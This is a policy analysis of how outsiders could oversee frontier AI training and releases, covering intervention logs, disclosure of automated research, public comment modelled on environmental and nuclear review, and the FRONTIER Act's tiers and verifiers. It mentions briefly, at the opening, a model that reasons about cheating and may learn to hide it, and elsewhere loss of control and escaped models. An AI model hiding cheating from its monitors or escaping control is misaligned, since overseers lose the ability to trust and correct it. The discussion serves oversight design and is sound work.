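A safety case written before a training run can't cover everything the company does during it. Suppose a model's written reasoning starts to mention cheating, and staff respond by training it on examples of more honest reasoning. Doing this once may be reasonable, but after twenty rounds the model may have learned only to stop mentioning cheating. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that developers log each such intervention and what prompted it, and share the log with outside reviewers. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how many interventions are too many. It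 expects little delay to releases because reviewers can work while training continues.

The log could also help with later models. OpenAI wants to be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as producing data or grading other models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. An outsider who learned that a model had misbehaved could then ask which newer models it had helped train.

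### The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on 26 October that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. The proposal would let the federal government see more of this work while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

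The group had already outlined a duty of this kind in August. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), developers would file confidential quarterly reports with the federal government on how far they have automated AI research and how people oversee it. The reports would centre on figures that an auditor could check. Developers would have to report any material change within four business days, the same deadline American public companies have for telling investors about many major events.

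ARI reasons that automated research is the ability most likely to make AI development move faster than any fixed schedule for reviewing safety standards. If officials update a standard once a year and companies double their research speed in that time, the standard may be out of date before it takes effect. Ziosi also expects California to need a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

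The figures would need careful definitions. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, but in its August risk report it estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. Both can be true, because an engineer who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But a company free to choose between the two measures could make its automation look dramatic or modest, so officials would need every company to report the same measure each quarter.

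Confidential federal reports would also leave the public relying on a government that has kept its own review framework secret. ARI could fix part of this by having the government publish the industry's combined figures each year. But there are only a handful of large developers, so a company might be able to use its own figures to estimate its rivals'.

### When a decision to train begins

A release usually has a date, but training starts gradually, with small experiments, a reservation of computing power, and a main run that the company may stop, restart or split into branches. OpenAI's guideline applies before a company continues a reinforcement learning run, when a capable model may already exist. The federal practices apply before a run starts, but allow one assessment to cover several runs. This saves paperwork, but a company could still be using an assessment written for one model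 when it trains a much stronger one.

The table shows what a company would typically know at four possible starting points, and what a rival could learn if word got out.

| Moment | What the company knows | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| It reserves the computing power | The rough size and date of the run | That a larger model is coming, perhaps many months ahead |
| It starts the main run | The data, the containment and the planned tests | The likely date of the next model |
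| It starts reinforcement learning | What the model can do so far | Which skills the company is working on |
| It gives the model to staff | Most of the test results | How close a release may be |

The best time to report depends on the purpose. A short notice to a regulator makes sense before the main training run, when there is little to report except the plan. The full safety case could follow before reinforcement learning, and an update before wide internal use. Companies would need to report again only if they changed something the safety case relied on, such as the model's access to the internet. Without this limit, a run with fifty branches could produce fifty nearly identical filings.

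### What a company can know before a run

Before the main training run, a company can't be sure what the model will be able to do. OpenAI only concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra once it had a model to test. A safety case that predicted Astra's exact abilities would have been mostly guesswork.

The company does know how it will contain the model, how often it will run tests, who can stop the run and how quickly someone will respond to an alert. It can also decide beforehand which results would make it stop. An early safety case should therefore read more like a plan with conditions than a verdict on the model. For example, the company could commit to pausing if the model solved more than half of a set of hacking tasks that its predecessor couldn't solve. An outsider could judge whether that limit was sensible without knowing how the model would score.

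The company should be able to change the plan during the run, for example if the model develops an ability that nobody planned for, as long as it records the change, the date and the reason.

Reinforcement learning is easier to assess in advance because the company already has a model to test. But a single test is weak evidence that an ability is absent. OpenAI's governance framework treats one-time test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompts may bring out more. The case should therefore include a margin for error and further tests during the run.

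### What early notice tells rivals

Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosing details such as a model's family or a company's use of computing power could tell competitors about a new training run well before release. A rival might then bring forward its own launch or skip some testing to keep up, so a rule meant to make training safer could make it less safe.

Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from secrets that a person can easily remember. Training data is the first kind, so a company can let reviewers study it on the company's own computers and limit how much data leaves them. A model's architecture may fit into a few sentences, which a reviewer can't forget after reading, and the date and size of a planned run are also easy to remember. Only confidentiality agreements and penalties protect these facts, so the early notice should go to very few people.

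However, companies don't always keep these facts secret. OpenAI announced that it had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and later that it had restarted it. Rivals can also learn something from seeing data centres being built. The training method is probably worth more to them than the date of the run. A regulator doesn't need the full method to ask whether the containment works.

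The danger also shrinks with time, because news of a run is most useful to a rival before the run begins and of very little use once the model is on sale. A regulator could therefore receive the notice at once and publish the run's date and approximate size after the release, or after a year if there is no release. That would give the public some record of models that companies train and use but never sell.

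## Public comment before a model is trained or released

If the public learns about a training run only once the model is on sale, nobody outside the developer can object in time. Public comment would let people object beforehand, and it is open to anyone, including people whom no company or government would have thought to ask.

### What counts as public comment

Public comment is a formal period in which anyone may respond to a proposal before it is final. Whoever makes the decision must consider the responses first and publish answers to the main points. For example, OpenAI could post a draft rule on when it would pause training, accept responses for 45 days, and publish the final rule with its reasons for rejecting the main objections.

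Publishing a document doesn't oblige a developer to answer comments on it. Anyone could criticise the Astra system card when it came out, but OpenAI had already made its decision and owed its critics no reply. A consultation is also weaker than public comment, because the decider can usually choose whom to ask and ignore what they say. A poll measures how many people hold a view but doesn't collect their reasons. However, a good poll is a better guide to what the public as a whole wants, because it asks a random sample, while commenters select themselves.

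### What the public could comment on

The public could comment on the government's rules for AI, a developer's safety framework, a whole class of releases, or the release of one model. Public comment is common only for government rules.

The California Department of Technology let anyone suggest changes to SB 53's definitions, such as that of a frontier model, until the end of May 2026. It must consider such input and send recommendations to the legislature every year. NIST revised its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models after one round of comments, then opened another. When the Commerce Department proposed that developers report on their advanced models, Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* supported the rule but warned that reporting wouldn't guarantee responsible behaviour. Any rulemaking under the proposed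 FRONTIER Act would normally be open to public comment too. The secret federal framework for reviewing unreleased models is an exception, and De Mooy warns that it could become permanent without public input.

No developer seems to have held a formal comment period on its framework. California requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but only after making them. xAI unintentionally came fairly close to a comment period when it published a draft six months before the final version. This gave outsiders plenty of time to react, but xAI didn't have to answer them.

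The best example of public comment on a class of releases came in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for views on open models. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) set a 30-day comment period and listed nine groups of questions. One question was whether 10²⁶ computing operations would remain a useful threshold for risk. Another was whether there were effective procedures, such as companies' own preparedness frameworks, for deciding how widely to release a model.

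NTIA used the responses for a report to the President and recommended that the government set criteria for which of these models should be tested before anyone released their weights. The request fell short of full public comment because NTIA promised to use the responses but not to answer them. Developers also still decided what to release, and they did not have to delay a model while the comments came in.

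OpenAI (2024), one of the respondents, argued that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars should test them for catastrophic risk whether or not they planned to release the weights, and that smaller developers shouldn't have to. NTIA's recommendation is compatible with this, though that doesn't show OpenAI influenced it.

In its response, OpenAI wrote that it would not deploy a model with a High or Critical risk unless its safeguards brought the risk down to "at most a 'Medium' level". Its current framework has no Medium level and calls for "sufficient" safeguards instead. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, but it made the promise harder to check, and a comment period would have given the public a chance to ask about it.

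There seems to be no example of a formal comment period on the release of an individual frontier model, and no detailed proposal for one, although an obscure proposal could easily exist. Several works discuss similar ideas. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) asks why AI systems don't face the same public accountability as projects that need an environmental impact statement, a published study of a project's effects. *FactSheets* (2018) mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst for an "algorithmic impact statement" based on the environmental kind. The AI Now Institute, a research group, made a similar proposal in 2018, which *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) describes as a repeated exchange between agencies, the public and outside experts. These proposals mostly concern organisations that use an algorithm for a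 particular purpose, such as sorting benefit claims. An impact statement for a frontier model would be much harder to write because the model has so many uses.

### Environmental impact statements and nuclear licences

American environmental law and nuclear licensing have decades of experience with public comment. The table compares them.

| | Environmental impact statements | Nuclear licensing |
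|---|---|---|
| Length of the period | Traditionally at least 45 days on a draft, though several agencies no longer have to publish one | At least 45 days on a draft environmental statement |
| What people see | The expected effects and the alternatives, within the limits of freedom-of-information law | The draft statement; parties to a hearing also receive other documents |
| Duty to respond | Traditionally, the agency responds in the final statement | Staff respond to comments; judges rule on the parties' challenges |
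| Remedy | A lawsuit over whether the agency followed the procedure | A lawsuit, but only for people admitted as parties to the hearing |

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires an environmental impact statement for major federal actions that would significantly affect the environment. An agency that wants to approve a highway through a wetland must describe the foreseeable effects, the harms it can't avoid, and reasonable alternatives, including not building the road. For decades, agencies published a draft, took comments, and responded to them in the final statement, according to *Responding to Comments on an Environmental Impact Statement* (2016), a guide from AASHTO, an association of state highway officials. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* gives an example from 1977, when a statement on storing oil in a Texas salt dome included fifteen pages of comments and responses.

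*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 of these reviews over 22 years and found that comments led to substantive changes in 62% of them. In 45 reviews, the agency changed its plans for reducing harm and credited the comments. Agencies switched to a different preferred option in only 21 of 104 reviews. Agencies may credit comments for changes they would have made anyway, to look responsive. Even so, the results suggest that comments on an AI release would be more likely to improve its safeguards than to stop it.

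The rules have since become much weaker. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately* (2026) reports that new procedures at several agencies limit public comment and make publishing a draft optional. The law still requires an agency to invite comments when it announces that it will prepare a statement, but at that point there is no analysis to comment on. Some agencies offer more. The U.S. Navy gave people 60 days to respond to one draft, instead of the usual 45, according to its *Public Comments* (2026).

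A lawsuit under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) offers only limited help. The act is "purely procedural", as the Supreme Court puts it, so a court can require an agency to consider the damage to a wetland but can't use the act to make the agency save it. In *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, Danko, Hernandez and Wagner count 32 substantive decisions under the act by federal appeals courts in 2025. Agencies won 22 outright and lost three outright.

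Nuclear licensing lets some people do more than comment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows at least 45 days for comments on a draft environmental statement, under its *Request for comments on draft environmental impact statement*. People who would be affected by a reactor can also ask to become parties to a contested hearing, in which independent judges consider specific objections to the licence. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new hearing rules that apply to proceedings announced from 3 December 2026. The most complex licensing reviews usually take 18 months. Parties must disclose relevant documents to one another, but can leave out nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications.

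In June 2025, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that opponents of a private nuclear waste site could not challenge its licence in court, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not admitted them as parties (Mondaq, *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue*, 2025). Commenting on the site's environmental review and writing to the commission did not entitle them to bring a challenge.

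### What carries over to AI

The comparison of alternatives may be the most useful thing to copy from environmental law. A developer could explain why it chose a general release over releasing the model only to security workers or waiting until it had better safeguards. Commenters could then argue for one of the other options, which is more practical than arguing about whether a model is safe.

The separate decision-maker in environmental review is harder to copy for AI releases. Under the Interior Department's procedures, an applicant may write the environmental documents, but a government bureau makes the decision. With an AI release, the company would write the analysis, read the objections and decide whether they had merit. It could answer them politely and change nothing. Agencies do this too, but their answers become part of a record that a court can examine.

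A law could let commenters sue a developer that ignored them, but rivals might use that right to delay each other's launches. Limiting the right to affected people, as in nuclear licensing, would be difficult because a frontier model has no equivalent of the people who live near a reactor. A more sensible law would let a regulator order the developer to answer a serious comment it had ignored, without stopping the release in the meantime.

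### Sixty days against seven weeks

The research organisation Epoch AI reports that a typical leading model stayed at the top of its capabilities index for roughly seven weeks in the period from February 2024 to June 2026. If a developer opened a 60-day comment period on the world's best model, a rival would typically release a better one before the period closed.

If OpenAI had opened a 60-day comment period when it issued its warning about Astra on 7 August, comments would have closed on 6 October. That is more than a month after Astra's release, and about when OpenAI had planned to release its next model. OpenAI would then have needed more time to read and answer the comments.

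The seven-week figure may overstate the harm to developers, because a delay that applied to all of them would change their relative positions much less. A delay that applied only to American companies would help their foreign competitors. Either way, users would have to wait. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for about two weeks at the government's request, it complained that such a process "keeps the best tools" from people who need them, according to ARY News' *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026). A 60-day period would be more than four times as long.

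A developer could avoid most of the delay by taking comments during training. The NRC holds hearings even when nobody contests a licence, and it used to hold them after its staff had finished their review. *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) reports that the NRC is making a similar change so that people can give their views earlier.

A developer would have less to show before a model has finished training. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies could state the capabilities they expect and the risk thresholds they have set. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends starting a safety case early in development and considering a redacted version for the public. People could comment on these plans while the model was still training, but they might miss the problem that turned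 out to matter. Comments on finished tests would be better informed, but waiting for them would delay the release. A reasonable compromise would be a second comment period of perhaps a week, held only for results that differed greatly from the company's forecast.

### Dangerous details and copied letters

Everyone must be able to read a document released for public comment, so it can't include the requests that get past a biological filter. People could still discuss whether a company should release a model knowing that such requests exist. They would have to take the company's word for how serious the weakness was, unless an evaluator had checked.

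Publishing comments can also be dangerous. NTIA told people to leave out confidential information because it would generally post their comments online unchanged. If a security researcher explained in a public comment how to get around Astra's safeguards, attackers could read it as easily as OpenAI could. A developer would need a private channel for such comments, and could publish how many it had received and whether it had fixed the problems.

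Organised campaigns produce many comments but few arguments. The Interior Department received about 6,601 submissions on its new environmental rules, according to its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). About 6,122 were copies or near-copies of two letters, and only about 458 were unique. The department summarised and answered the unique, substantive comments. This seems fair, since a comment period is meant to collect reasons, and repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger.

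Language models make this sorting harder, because a campaign can now give every supporter a differently worded letter. If one person spent ten minutes on each comment that looks unique, the 458 comments would take about 76 hours, or two weeks of work. If a model had reworded all the copied letters, that person would have 6,580 comments to read, which would take about 1,100 hours, or 27 weeks.

Language models can also help sort comments. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) studies this for environmental reviews, where experts find the work slow and tedious. It warns that misreading or ignoring people's concerns could lead to lawsuits and a loss of public trust. An AI developer that used its own model to summarise objections to that model's successor would also have a conflict of interest. It could publish all the comments that were safe to publish, so that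 critics could check the summary.

The Interior Department's rules also show that public comment can have little effect when it comes late. The department put the new rules into effect in July 2025, took comments for the next 30 days, and finalized the rules in February 2026. It made some small changes and restored a few provisions, but wrote that none of the comments had changed its conclusion. The comments may not have justified a different conclusion, but reaching one would have required the department to reverse a decision it was already carrying out.

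### Technical findings and acceptable risk

Most people can't judge whether a model can break into a hardened operating system, so OpenAI would have learned nothing about Astra's abilities from public letters calling it harmless or a threat to the internet. On technical findings, a comment period helps mainly by reaching experts the developer didn't hire.

Some of those experts may not think of themselves as AI experts. The person who runs a hospital's computers knows how long it takes to install a security fix on a scanner that patients need every day. If that takes four months, a plan that gives defenders a two-week head start won't protect the hospital. An evaluator could test the model for weeks without learning about this delay.

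Expertise doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer estimates that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause a pandemic, and also expects the model to speed up medical research. Specialists can improve both estimates, but they have no special authority to decide whether everyone else should accept that risk for that benefit. If people who bear a risk are owed a way to respond, as the argument from legitimacy holds, they most need a way to respond to the decision about how much risk to accept.

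Comments are a poor measure of what the public would accept, because the people who write them tend to have strong views or something to gain. The developer can learn from their reasons what it has overlooked, and a poll of a random sample could then measure how widely people share those concerns.

### When developers have asked the public

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 may be the closest any developer has come to inviting comment on a single model. The company worried that people could use the model to write phishing emails, so it published a small version first and larger ones over time. OpenAI wrote that this would give people time to assess the models and "discuss their societal implications". It released the full model after seeing no significant misuse.

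This was a sensible experiment, but OpenAI didn't promise to answer anyone. It said the lack of misuse persuaded it to go ahead, rather than anything people had written. The method also depends on early versions being fairly harmless. When OpenAI releases a model like Astra in stages today, selected organisations get it first, so most of the public can't test it before the wider release.

Developers have also asked people how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. It later adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025 and made some changes to its published rules for model behaviour in response. Neither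 exercise covered how dangerous a model could be before the company had to withhold it from users.

### Comment on the criteria once a year

A yearly comment period on each developer's criteria would avoid most of these problems. As part of the yearly review that California already requires, large developers could publish a draft, take comments for 45 days, and publish the final version with answers to the main objections. No release would have to wait for comments, and the draft would need to include very little dangerous detail.

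OpenAI's unstated limit on how far its monitors' reliability may decline would be a good subject for the first round. OpenAI could propose a figure and explain it. Researchers could argue that the limit was too loose or that the test behind it was easy to game, and OpenAI would have to reply before it knew how its next model would score.

If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, a yearly round of comments would have to cover about seven leading models. Some would have abilities that nobody had in mind when the comments closed. The developer would need to be free to tighten its criteria immediately and take comments afterwards, but it would have to take comments before loosening them. It won't always be clear whether a change tightens or loosens the criteria. A developer that replaces a test may honestly believe the new one is stricter, and outsiders may need to see results from both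 before they can agree.

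## Matching access to the audience and the size of the risk

Everyone in a public comment period reads the same document, so it can't include anything that would help an attacker. Staged access gives different audiences different material at different times, according to their role and the size of the risk. For example, the public might read a developer's criteria while evaluators also see the requests that get past its filters. The rule for weighing benefits against leaks supports staged access because it favours showing dangerous material to few people and the rest to many.

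A law on staged access also has to categorize developers, because a start-up with one model may need less scrutiny than OpenAI. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, categorizes both developers and audiences.

### Who would see what under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive most of the filings. The table shows what each audience would get from a developer in the highest of the bill's three tiers, the tier with the most duties.

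| Material | The public | Parties with a particular stake | Evaluators | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The safety framework, after redaction | Same as the public | The uncut framework | The uncut framework |
| Test results | Results of risk assessments, in a transparency report due by release | Same as the public | Whatever they reasonably need, uncut | The uncut transparency report and the evaluators' findings |
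| Safeguard details | Whatever the developer doesn't redact | Same as the public | Whatever they reasonably need, under security rules | The evaluators' findings, with supporting material on request |
| Decision record | None, though published findings may cover governance | Same as the public | Records and staff, where reasonably necessary | Only what the evaluators' supporting material contains |
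| Incidents | No direct access | Congress gets anonymised yearly totals | Whatever they reasonably need | A report within 72 hours |

Evaluators would gain the most, because they would have a legal right to the "materials, records, personnel, systems" they reasonably need, which should include the memo approving a release. OpenAI's current assessors have no such right.

Regulators would also see more than they do under state law. A developer that redacts a framework or transparency report before publishing it would have to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version, which California and New York let developers withhold.

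The public might see less of developers' safeguards than it does now. The bill lets a developer redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which the state laws don't list as a separate ground for redaction. A safety framework largely describes such mechanisms, so a developer could redact much of it. The Under Secretary may write rules on how developers justify their redactions, and how much they could withhold would depend largely on how strict those rules were.

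The bill also stages access over time. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons, such as to a few trusted testers, may delay its public report until the wider release. It must still give the Under Secretary the report by the time the testers get the model.

### What each tier owes

The lowest tier covers any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If they discover an incident that puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

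The bill defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone gets hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could still have argued that it didn't have to, because the bill doesn't define loss of control.

The transparency report must include the risk assessments a company carried out under its safety framework. But companies in the lowest tier don't need a framework, and a company without one could apparently leave that part of the report empty.

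The middle tier covers "large" developers, which together with their affiliates have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, register with the Under Secretary, and file a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which California doesn't do.

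Large developers must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their frameworks. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. That might rule out Accenture as Anthropic's auditor, depending on whether their joint business group counts as a financial interest.

The highest tier covers "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must also retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. This verifier judges whether the company's promises are good enough, while an auditor checks whether the company kept them.

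The verifier reports at least every six months, to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't soften the text first. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to say whether it thinks that is enough, and the company must pass this opinion to the Under Secretary. A redacted version of the report goes on the company's website within 30 days.

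Verifiers would check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and thinks it has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is only $100 million, so the model would pass easily, even if the benefits went to the company's customers and the harm to everyone else.

The company would choose its own verifier, so verifiers might compete by being lenient. To counter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, praises the bill for holding verifiers accountable for what happens in practice. The rule could also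 lead verifiers to report every small weakness to protect their licences, and officials might then miss the serious ones.

Verifiers report on a fixed schedule that isn't tied to the company's releases. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after Astra, and at that pace it could release five or six models between two reports. A verifier that decides its earlier approval no longer holds must report this within seven days, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time. But the company can release a model without waiting for either.

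The first reports could also take more than two years to arrive. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier three months later, the companies would have until late November 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until May 2029.

### Three companies with equally dangerous models

Suppose three companies each train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the models are equally good at breaking into hospitals' computer systems.

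| Company | AI spending over three years | Revenue over three years | Tier | Publishes a framework? | Needs a yearly audit? | Needs a licensed verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 billion | $0 | Lowest | No | No | No |
| B | $1.2 billion | $60 million | Large | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | $12 billion | $6 billion | Very large | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Company A spends more than twice as much as Company B, but has fewer duties because it has no revenue. If Company A used its model only internally, it would publish nothing and file no regular reports. Officials would learn about the model only if there was an incident or someone told them. A laboratory with patient investors could easily stay in this position for years.

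If Company A began selling its model in March and passed $50 million in revenue in June, its framework would be due 90 days later, in September. Its customers would have been using the model for six months by then.

Revenue is worth considering because it roughly measures how many people use a company's models, and so how many could misuse them. Considering it also protects companies that can't afford much paperwork. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". But revenue doesn't measure the risk that someone will steal a model or that it will escape its developer's control, and a company that has spent $3 billion can afford an audit even if its revenue is low.

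The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Dropping the revenue requirement for large developers would be a smaller change. Company A would then have to publish a framework, but a start-up that spent $200 million would still be exempt.

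The bill could even free some companies from a state duty without giving them a federal one. A developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over the past three years must publish a framework in California, but it wouldn't count as large under the bill. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill's limits on state law are aimed at closely related laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

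As developers learn to do more with less computing power, dangerous models can fall below a fixed compute threshold. The Under Secretary must consider these efficiency gains when reviewing the threshold but may only raise it, even though such gains are mostly a reason to lower it.

The bill's tiers depend on computing power and spending, which are weak evidence of what any one model can do. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) instead describes the bill as setting obligations according to a system's capabilities. Spending thresholds have a practical advantage, since a company knows what it has spent before it has a model to test. A law based only on dangerous abilities would also give companies a reason not to look for them. It would make more sense to use spending and computing power to decide who must run the tests, and the results to decide how much scrutiny the model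 gets.

### Whether the Under Secretary gets the full audit report

The bill is unclear on whether the Under Secretary would receive a large developer's yearly audit report in full. It requires the developer to send "a copy of the redacted report" and gives the Under Secretary access to the redacted report on request. But its general rule on redactions requires a developer that cuts anything from a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. That rule seems to apply to the audit report, because the developer must publish it.

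The Under Secretary should probably get the full report. A developer can obey all of these provisions by sending both versions, and the general rule makes no exception for audits. But a developer with an embarrassing audit would have a reasonable argument for sending only the redacted version. Courts often apply a specific rule over a general one, and an official who already had the full report would not need a right to request the redacted one. Trahan's office mentions only the redacted report in its summary. The sponsors could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

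The full report matters because it must describe where and why the company departed from its framework, and those are the passages a company would most like to cut.

Verifiers' reports are less of a problem. The verifier sends its report directly to the Under Secretary, and the limits on redaction apply only to the public version. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can also demand the unredacted report and the material behind it. If either of them, or a state attorney general who has chosen to receive reports, thinks the company cut too much from the public version, the Under Secretary must review the cuts within 30 days. The state laws don't require anyone to conduct such a review.

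Only the verifiers' material has a specific exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. To withhold an unredacted framework or an incident report from a journalist, the government would have to rely on the act's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

### From a warning to an emergency order

A verifier that concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion. The time the verifier takes to reach it doesn't count toward the deadline. The Secretary may then issue an emergency order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The order can apply to a developer in any tier, including Company A.

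The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, but courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A final order needs written findings and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings. A model could therefore be unavailable for 135 days before any renewal.

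Anthropic would have been better off under the bill's rules in June, when the government gave it ninety minutes to comply with a directive. An emergency order has to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The bill also makes these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

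Congressional committees would get a copy of every order within three days. The public would see only final orders, so customers of a suspended model might wait more than six weeks for an official explanation.

Under the bill, the government has much less power when a danger is serious but not imminent. If a verifier reported that a company's safeguards were inadequate and the company's response wasn't enough, the Under Secretary could order another assessment, but there is no clear penalty for ignoring a recommendation. Fathom wants officials to be able to make companies fix inadequate safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

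Any member of the public can report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill also lacks protections for employees who blow the whistle, although the draft it grew out of had them. California's whistleblower protections might survive, since they aren't among the subjects on which the bill limits state law.

### Where the bill stands

The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December.

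On 19 November Trahan outlined revisions that would keep stronger state laws in force, expand independent verification, and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The power to order corrections would largely meet Fathom's criticism. A week later, she had not published the revised text.

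Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The Associated Press reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming every member voted.

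### Rival designs

Anthropic has pitched its own draft bill to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico. Under the bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine developers and their models periodically, and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model.

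After its experience in June, Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a judge involved. A judge would also be useful for reviewing the evidence, since judges are independent of both the company and the Commerce Department. But waiting for a ruling before suspending a model takes time, and an escaped model could do a lot of damage in a day. A judge could instead review the suspension within a few days of its start.

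Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It does have one advantage, whistleblower protection, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI*. The same article argues that the draft would be almost useless because no incident so far has caused the 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the $1 billion in damage, that would justify a suspension. That seems too harsh, since the draft also covers foreseeable harm. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures.

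OpenAI has favoured working through the states. In July Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, argued for "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws would become a national standard before Congress acts. For outsiders, that would mostly mean the kind of access California provides, plus the yearly compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028. OpenAI's September guidelines on training go further than those laws or the FRONTIER Act, saying that structured safety documents should be mandatory before reinforcement learning continues.

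*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes basing safeguards on danger instead of money. Within six months, federal agencies and national laboratories would publish a common scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, similar to the biosafety levels for biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

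Such a scale would require the same safeguards for Company A's model as for Company C's. It would also give every developer the same criteria, so outsiders could compare companies directly. But it would be difficult to write, because a frontier model may have abilities that its developer hasn't found yet, whereas a biosafety level can rest on what scientists know about a particular virus. Six months is very little time to agree on tests for those undiscovered abilities.

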